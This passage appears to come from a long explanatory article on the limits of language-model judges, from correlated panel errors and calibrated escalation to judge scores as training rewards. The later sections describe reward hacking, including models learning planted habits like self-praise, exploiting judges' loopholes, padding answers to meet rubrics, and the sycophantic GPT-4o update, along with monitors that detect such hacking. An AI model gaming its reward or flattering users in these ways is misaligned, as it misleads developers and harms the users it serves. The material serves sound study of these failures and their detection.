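Here *q*ᵢ is the quality of the reply, *c*ᵢ is the distracting feature, *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are how strongly the judge responds to each, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the judge's random error. Averaging many judges' scores reduces the random errors but leaves the effect of *c*ᵢ in place if most judges respond to it in the same direction. CARE estimates both factors from the correlations among the judges' scores, without human labels, and then uses only the quality factor.

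The researchers tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges on 12 public datasets. It had the lowest error on all six datasets where judges gave scores, and one of its two versions had the best accuracy on five of the six where judges chose between labels or answers. The largest reported reduction in error against a majority vote was 26.8%, but on that dataset simple averaging alone cut the error from 0.851 to 0.686. CARE cut it to 0.623, which is 9% lower than with averaging. Results also depended on the version. On one preference dataset, the first version was right 54% of the time and the second 70%, compared with 63% for a majority vote.

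CARE also reduced the influence of impressive presentation. Adding a fake citation to replies shifted the average of the judges' scores by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's combined score by 0.23.

Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the others, because the judges supply too little independent information, but didn't test CARE. Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with Kohli's, because they used small judges with visible biases, which left more for a correction to remove. Many verdicts were still wrong after the correction. On votes from Chatbot Arena, CARE raised accuracy from 52% to 58%.

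CARE must also identify which factor represents quality. By default, it uses the factor behind the strongest shared variation among the judges. If every judge prefers brisk emails and that preference dominates their scores, CARE will treat briskness as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default is doubtful. This would work for the email if the raters knew what each manager had written.

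### Nine judges without the manager's message

Nine companies could use different data, designs and methods to train nine judges that are all superb at understanding people. If a developer asked all nine judges to compare the three-sentence email with a version that keeps the thanks and the colleague's name, none of them would have the manager's message.

As before, suppose that seven in ten users want to keep their manager's goodwill and the other three need only a one-line no. All nine judges choose the warmer version for every user, so they are unanimous even on the three in ten they get wrong. They make these errors because of the missing message, not because of their training.

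The panel would still be useful if the judges sometimes made random errors. Suppose each judge picks the less likely version 10% of the time, independently of the others. A single judge is then right for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of users. A majority vote of nine removes almost all of these errors and raises accuracy to 70%, but even a panel of a thousand could not raise it further.

The formula for effective votes shows the same limit. Each judge errs for 10% of the first kind of user and 90% of the second, or 34% overall, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is

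$$\varphi = \frac{0.7\times 0.3\times(0.9-0.1)^2}{0.34\times 0.66} = 0.60$$

Nine judges with this correlation count as 1.55 independent votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges do, even though they were trained entirely separately. Their errors are independent given the transcript, but Condorcet's theorem requires them to be independent given the right answer. As the panel grows, its majority settles on the most likely answer given the transcript, which is wrong for three users in ten.

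Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among today's judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make a panel of nine worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Developers might achieve this by using more varied models, which would reduce misreadings of what is in the transcript. Helping the other three users would still require someone to supply the manager's message, which the transcript lacks.

If a panel decides by majority vote, giving the user's message to only one judge isn't enough. When the message says that the user's manager wants one line, the judge who sees it would choose the short email and lose by eight votes to one. The developer should give the message to every judge, or let the informed judge decide.

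### Sending uncertain cases to people

A developer can accept the verdicts that seem safe and send the rest elsewhere. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method for doing this with a statistical guarantee. A judge gives a verdict on a pair of answers, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is at least a threshold *λ*, the developer accepts the verdict. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the method ends without a verdict, and the developer can then ask a person.

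To set *λ*, the developer needs a calibration set, meaning a sample of cases that people have already judged. She chooses the highest rate of disagreement she will tolerate, *α*. The method starts with a very high threshold, where the judge accepts few cases, and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates a cautious upper estimate of how often accepted verdicts disagree with people, and it stops before that estimate exceeds *α*. The result is

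$$\Pr(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The developer also chooses the probability that this holds, such as 90%, because the calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. Where there are several annotators, "people" means the majority of them.

Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident when asked directly how confident they were. They instead show the judge a few examples of one annotator's choices, ask it to judge the new case, repeat this for several annotators and average the results. If the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence is low.

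With 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, it gave a verdict on 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of trials. The judges included Mistral-7B and GPT-4-turbo, which are now far out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, and a better judge would leave fewer cases undecided.

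People also agreed less on the cases the system declined to judge. On average, 82% of people chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90% in the cases it judged. Low confidence is therefore a useful sign that people may disagree about a request.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, not to each one. If a developer had 10,000 pairs of summaries and the system accepted verdicts on 55.7% of them at the 90% target, as many as 557 of the 5,570 accepted verdicts could contradict the majority of annotators without breaking the guarantee, and nobody would review them because the judge's confidence was high.

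New cases must also resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some assistants and tested on answers from others, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials. They didn't test a change in users, such as moving from students' emails to managers' emails.

Most importantly for judging intent, the guarantee covers agreement with whoever labelled the calibration set. If annotators who never saw the manager's message approved the three-sentence email, a judge that approves it too counts as agreeing with people under the guarantee. A developer could calibrate on the users' own verdicts instead, and the guarantee would then cover what the developer cares about. But if users split seven to three on a request, no judge can reach 90% agreement on it, so a well-calibrated judge would have to decline it. If most requests were like that, the system would decline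 most of them.

### Errors that nobody reviews

A second judge helps when it is right where the first is wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger and more expensive model. Of 1,610 pairs of answers, 31% went to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch's similar arrangement with rubrics beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Stronger second judges did not improve on this result.

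The tasks probably explain the difference. Many of the pairs in *JEV-as-a-Judge* involved mathematics, code or logic, where a model that reasons for longer can find the right answer. The arrangement worked less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, and on prose with no reference answer, where all the judges tested were confident but did little better than chance. An email to a manager is more like that prose than like a maths problem.

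A developer with a panel can use disagreement among the judges, instead of one judge's confidence, to choose which items people should review. In Kohli's results on MNLI, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and their majority was wrong on 251 of those (36.9%). Sending every disputed item to people would have exposed 90% of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have had to review about two-thirds of the items. The review would have missed the other 29 errors, which were unanimous. In the thought experiment with nine flawless readers, every error is unanimous, so this rule would catch none.

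To find such errors, a developer has to check some of the unanimous verdicts. At the rate Kohli found, a random sample of 50 would contain four or five errors on average and would have less than a 1% chance of containing none. The verdict on the three-sentence email should be reviewed by the man who sent it or someone he has allowed to read his manager's message, because an annotator with only the transcript would probably make the same error as the panel.

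## Judge scores as a training signal

A judge that approves the three-sentence email gives a misleading score to a developer comparing assistants. If the judge's scores are used in training, that approval also makes the assistant more likely to write similar emails. The next man who asks for a "shorter and more confident" refusal may then also get one without his thanks and his colleague's name, and the same judge will approve it.

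### From verdict to update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developer wants.

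Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several replies to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, give its central formula, shown here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

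Here *r*ᵢ is the score of reply *i* in a group of *G* replies, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Under the writing teacher's rubric, email A, the brush-off, scored 10 out of 10, and email B, which keeps the thanks and the name, scored 7. Suppose the model writes two emails of each kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean score is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.17. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the A emails an advantage of +0.87 and the B emails −0.87. The update therefore makes the assistant more likely to write emails like A, which risk the manager's goodwill. Dividing by the standard deviation would produce the same advantages if the scores were 0.86 and 0.84, so a slight bias can affect training as much as a large difference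 in quality. Some versions of GRPO omit this division. If all the replies get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Ties are a reason to calculate rubric scores differently in training. Under the earlier formula, any negative total becomes zero, so a bad reply can tie with a terrible one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives credit for avoiding each fault:

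$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Criterion *k* is worth *w*ₖ points, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds. Emails A and B both avoid the fault worth −5, so they score 15/15 and 12/15.

Developers can also train on preference pairs. A judge picks the better of two replies, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The *ThoughtTrace* experiment used pairs, though the rewritten reply always counted as the winner. A pair records which reply won but not by how much. Developers often collect all their pairs before training starts, so they know which replies the judge has to grade. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps grading new replies as the model changes in response to the judge's scores, and some of these replies may be unlike any that developers tested the judge on.

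### Noise and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for reply *y* to prompt *x* as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

The first part is the reply's true quality, the second is systematic bias that depends on features of the reply, such as flattery, and the third is random noise. They define reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls.

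When a request is vague, the assistant can ask a clarifying question or make a confident guess.

| Reply | True quality | Bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Confident guess | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 |

If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 were added to every score, an unbiased judge would score the guess above the question in 32% of single comparisons, because the noise often exceeds the true gap of 0.2. Averaged over 100 independent comparisons, the guess would score higher only about once in a million times. With the biased judge, the gap is the same size but favours the guess, so the question would score higher in 32% of single comparisons and almost never on the average of 100. More data therefore reduces errors caused by noise but makes the biased judge favour guessing more consistently.

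The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no verdicts. Let *ρ*₊ be the share of bad replies that the judge passes and *ρ*₋ the share of good replies that it fails. If the errors are otherwise random, the gap between the average scores of good and bad replies is 1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋. A judge that errs 20% of the time in each direction gives good replies an average score of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction.

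Models can tolerate a surprising amount of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on maths and reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions. Its test score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30% noise. In another study, which fixed the length of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Judges' errors are seldom purely random. Even *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the noise in model judges as "neither uniform nor independent".

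A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a proof that this adjusted reward equals the true one on average:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_{+}}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}$$

The judge's verdict, *R̃*, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When both error rates are 20%, the correction changes a pass to 1.33 and a fail to −0.33, so good replies average 1 and bad ones average 0. The correction assumes that the judge passes all bad replies at the same rate. If the judge passes confident misreadings more often than hesitant ones, the correction doesn't remove that bias. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed, even when it used the true error rates, when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes.

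Errors caused by missing context don't average out either. If a judge always scores replies as if users want to keep their manager's goodwill, it will train the assistant to write the warm email for everyone, including users who need only one line. A clarifying question could serve both groups, but the assistant will learn to ask one only if the judge scores it highly enough.

### Planted biases

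In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of each reply, so it is hard to tell when a bias is taking over. Wang and colleagues solved this by introducing biases themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with two judges that both ran on Qwen3.5-27B. One judge graded replies against a rubric, and its score was the "clean" reward. The other checked for one habit and added a bonus of 0.5 to replies that showed it. They trained the model on the total.

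The four habits were using particular words, adding blessings, praising one's own answer and following a particular layout. Wang and colleagues rewarded each habit in two training runs, one on general instructions from the VerInstruct dataset and one on health questions from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. In the other two, which rewarded blessings in VerInstruct and the layout in HealthBench, the model didn't pick up the habit. The researchers suspect that the habit was too rare in those runs for the model to discover in the time available.

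They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures had passed set thresholds: the gap between total and clean rewards, and the share of high-scoring replies with the habit.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Start of hacking (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
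| VerInstruct | Particular layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in successful and unsuccessful replies before hacking began. At 1, it was equally common in both, and at 0.5, its odds were half as high in the successful ones. Self-praise, which mostly appeared in poor replies, took far longer to spread than habits that were equally common in good and poor replies. Six runs of one small model are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that an assistant would quickly pick up a judge's preference for confident replies, since many good replies are confident.

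Hacking damaged the model's abilities. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Arena-Hard, which also relies on a language-model judge, did not show some of the damage. The model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gave higher scores to the habits the model had learned.

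The researchers then built a monitor to find the start of hacking from the training log, without access to the clean reward. The monitor is a language model that compares early and late replies and runs its own calculations. Its best version estimated the start with an average error of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, also detected hacking in all six runs, but its average error was 45 to 70 steps, depending on the Claude model. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

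This comparison doesn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm, because all six runs contained hacking. Each run also had a single, obvious habit to find. If an assistant gradually stopped asking questions, the change would probably be harder to notice.

### Which flaws a model finds

A judge may have many flaws, but a model in training will exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer to maths problems, and how often the model produced each kind before reinforcement learning began. They multiplied the two to get a flaw's exposure:

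$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

*N* is the number of replies per training step (256 in this study), *p* is the share of replies that contain the flaw, and *a* is the share of those that the judge accepts. A flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces in only 0.1% of replies has an exposure of 0.23. One that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but the model produces in 4% of replies has an exposure of 3.07, so the model should exploit it first.

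The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

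Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, probably because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If one reply in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.5. If six pass, each one's advantage is about 0.5. On a problem the model can rarely solve, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly.

These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues had to teach it the worthless answers first. Without that step, such answers made up only 19 of 174,760 replies, and the model didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps. Recent judges may also be less vulnerable. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 1.5% of problems, so they didn't train a model against it.

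GRPO also affects the clarifying question in the invented example, because a model learns only from the replies it writes. On VagueBench, GPT-5.4 asked a question on only 1.6% of the queries with unclear goals. At that rate, about 12% of groups of eight replies would contain a question, and the model could learn nothing about asking from the rest. In a group with one question and seven guesses, the average scores of 0.5 for the question and 0.7 for a guess would give the question an advantage of about −2.5, so training would strongly discourage something the model already did rarely. With the true values of 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage would be +2.5.

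### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can also raise its score without exploiting the judge's mistakes if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

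At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three checking models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, a growing share of the model's gains was undeserved. In about a third of the undeserved credits, the judge gave credit when the reply met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the reply hadn't stated. A judge that did this might decide that the email keeps the manager's goodwill because it sounds polite.

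The stronger judge made fewer of these errors, but training with its rubrics still made the model's answers worse by other measures. The three checking models preferred the medically trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

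About 90% of the rubric points in the sample were for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

No people compared the answers in this experiment, and the researchers could afford only one training run per setting. The checking models may have biases, but a bias towards longer answers can't explain why they favoured the original model's shorter ones.

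### A judge tuned to 80% agreement

Before training an assistant with a judge, a developer may adjust the judge's prompt until its verdicts match a set of labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this can mislead. Its judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 collections of code, the judge gave exactly the same score as human experts on 80% of them. On all 54 collections, its agreement with the reference labels was 51.9%.

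If the 54 included those 15, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the first 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop probably reflects overfitting, meaning the prompt suited the tuning examples better than new ones. But the standard also changed, because people labelled only the first 15 and a model calibrated on those labels labelled the rest. The first figure was also imprecise, since 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. No assistant was trained on this judge's scores, so the study shows only how a judge that seems good at first can match later labels less often, even before training begins.

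Wahi also reports cases in which an automatic system rewrote assistants' prompts to raise their scores. In one, the share of explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt made the assistant use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the assistant was no better at finding faults in contracts.

In another case, a software error reversed some of the human reviewers' labels. The assistant had correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the reversed label marked this as a mistake, so the system deleted the tax rules from the assistant's prompt. Annotators who never saw the manager's message could do similar damage by labelling the colleague's name as padding.

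### The GPT-4o update

A developer who distrusts judges could train on users' ratings instead. In April 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the new version within days.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

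*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account a few days later listed several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and updates to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish figures for each change, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

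Users' ratings can have their own bias. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes the signal useful, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The new version did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one could easily have shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

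### Does training on judges' scores improve assistants?

There is good evidence that training on judge scores can improve a model, especially where researchers can check the results against something other than the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before.

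Mahmoud and colleagues also trained their model on medical questions. Its HealthBench score improved until the end of training with the stronger judge, but with the weak judge it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Neither model had trained on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, so this is a partial human check, although a language model did the grading. HealthBench also has the weakness they identified, because about three-quarters of its points reward including something.

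A higher test score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. The model may have seen the test problems before, or training may have brought out skills it already had. The effect was weak or absent in other model families, but 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

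In Cheng and colleagues' study of "oracular" replies, people compared the results of training. The training clearly changed the assistants, but how often people chose the retrained version depended on whether they were thinking about their own preference or about reasoning for themselves.

### Remedies during training

One remedy is to retrain the judge when a flaw is found. In an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers searched for worthless answers that a judge accepted and retrained the judge to reject them. When they trained a model with the retrained judge, wrongly accepted answers fell from an average of 655 to 42 per run, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first flaw that a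 model had exploited, the model in two such runs exploited a different flaw only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

A second judge can help detect when a model is exploiting the judge used to train it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades replies to new kinds of prompt every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If their scores diverge, the model may be exploiting the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This measure closely followed the scores from the three checking models (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of those scores' peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

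These warnings work only for errors the second judge doesn't share. In one study Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as a check. A second judge without the manager's message would also miss the brush-off.

Developers can also combine the judge's scores with other signals. Suppose that in the invented example the developer adds verdicts from users who have seen how things turned out, and that these match the true values of 0.8 for the question and 0.6 for the guess. If the users' verdicts have weight *w* and the judge's scores have weight 1 − *w*, the question scores 0.5 + 0.3*w* and the guess 0.7 − 0.1*w*. The question scores higher only if *w* is more than one half, so a little good feedback wouldn't be enough. If the users instead gave a thumbs-up immediately and also preferred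 the guess, no weighting would make the question score higher.

Experiments with trusted checkers also suggest that occasional correction may not be enough. In controlled tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing the faulty reward with a correct one every ten steps helped when the fault had only stalled learning. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to replace the reward every two steps, and the model still kept producing the flawed answers. In another study, which used the model's own majority answer as the reward, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they picked them at random.

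Human checks are most informative when the developer keeps them out of training. In his largest test, Wahi hid 19 of the 100 cases from the automatic system that rewrote the assistant's prompt. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 on the hidden ones, which suggests a real improvement, though the 10.5-point gain represents only two cases. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns from hands-on testing block a release even when the measurements look good.

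To check whether an assistant is getting better at understanding people, the developer could ask users to record what they want and, later, whether they got it. She would use their answers only to decide whether to continue training. A fall in satisfaction from 70% to 60% would be serious, but to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, she would need about 350 users at each of two points in training. That costs far more than running a judge, so she could do it only a few times.
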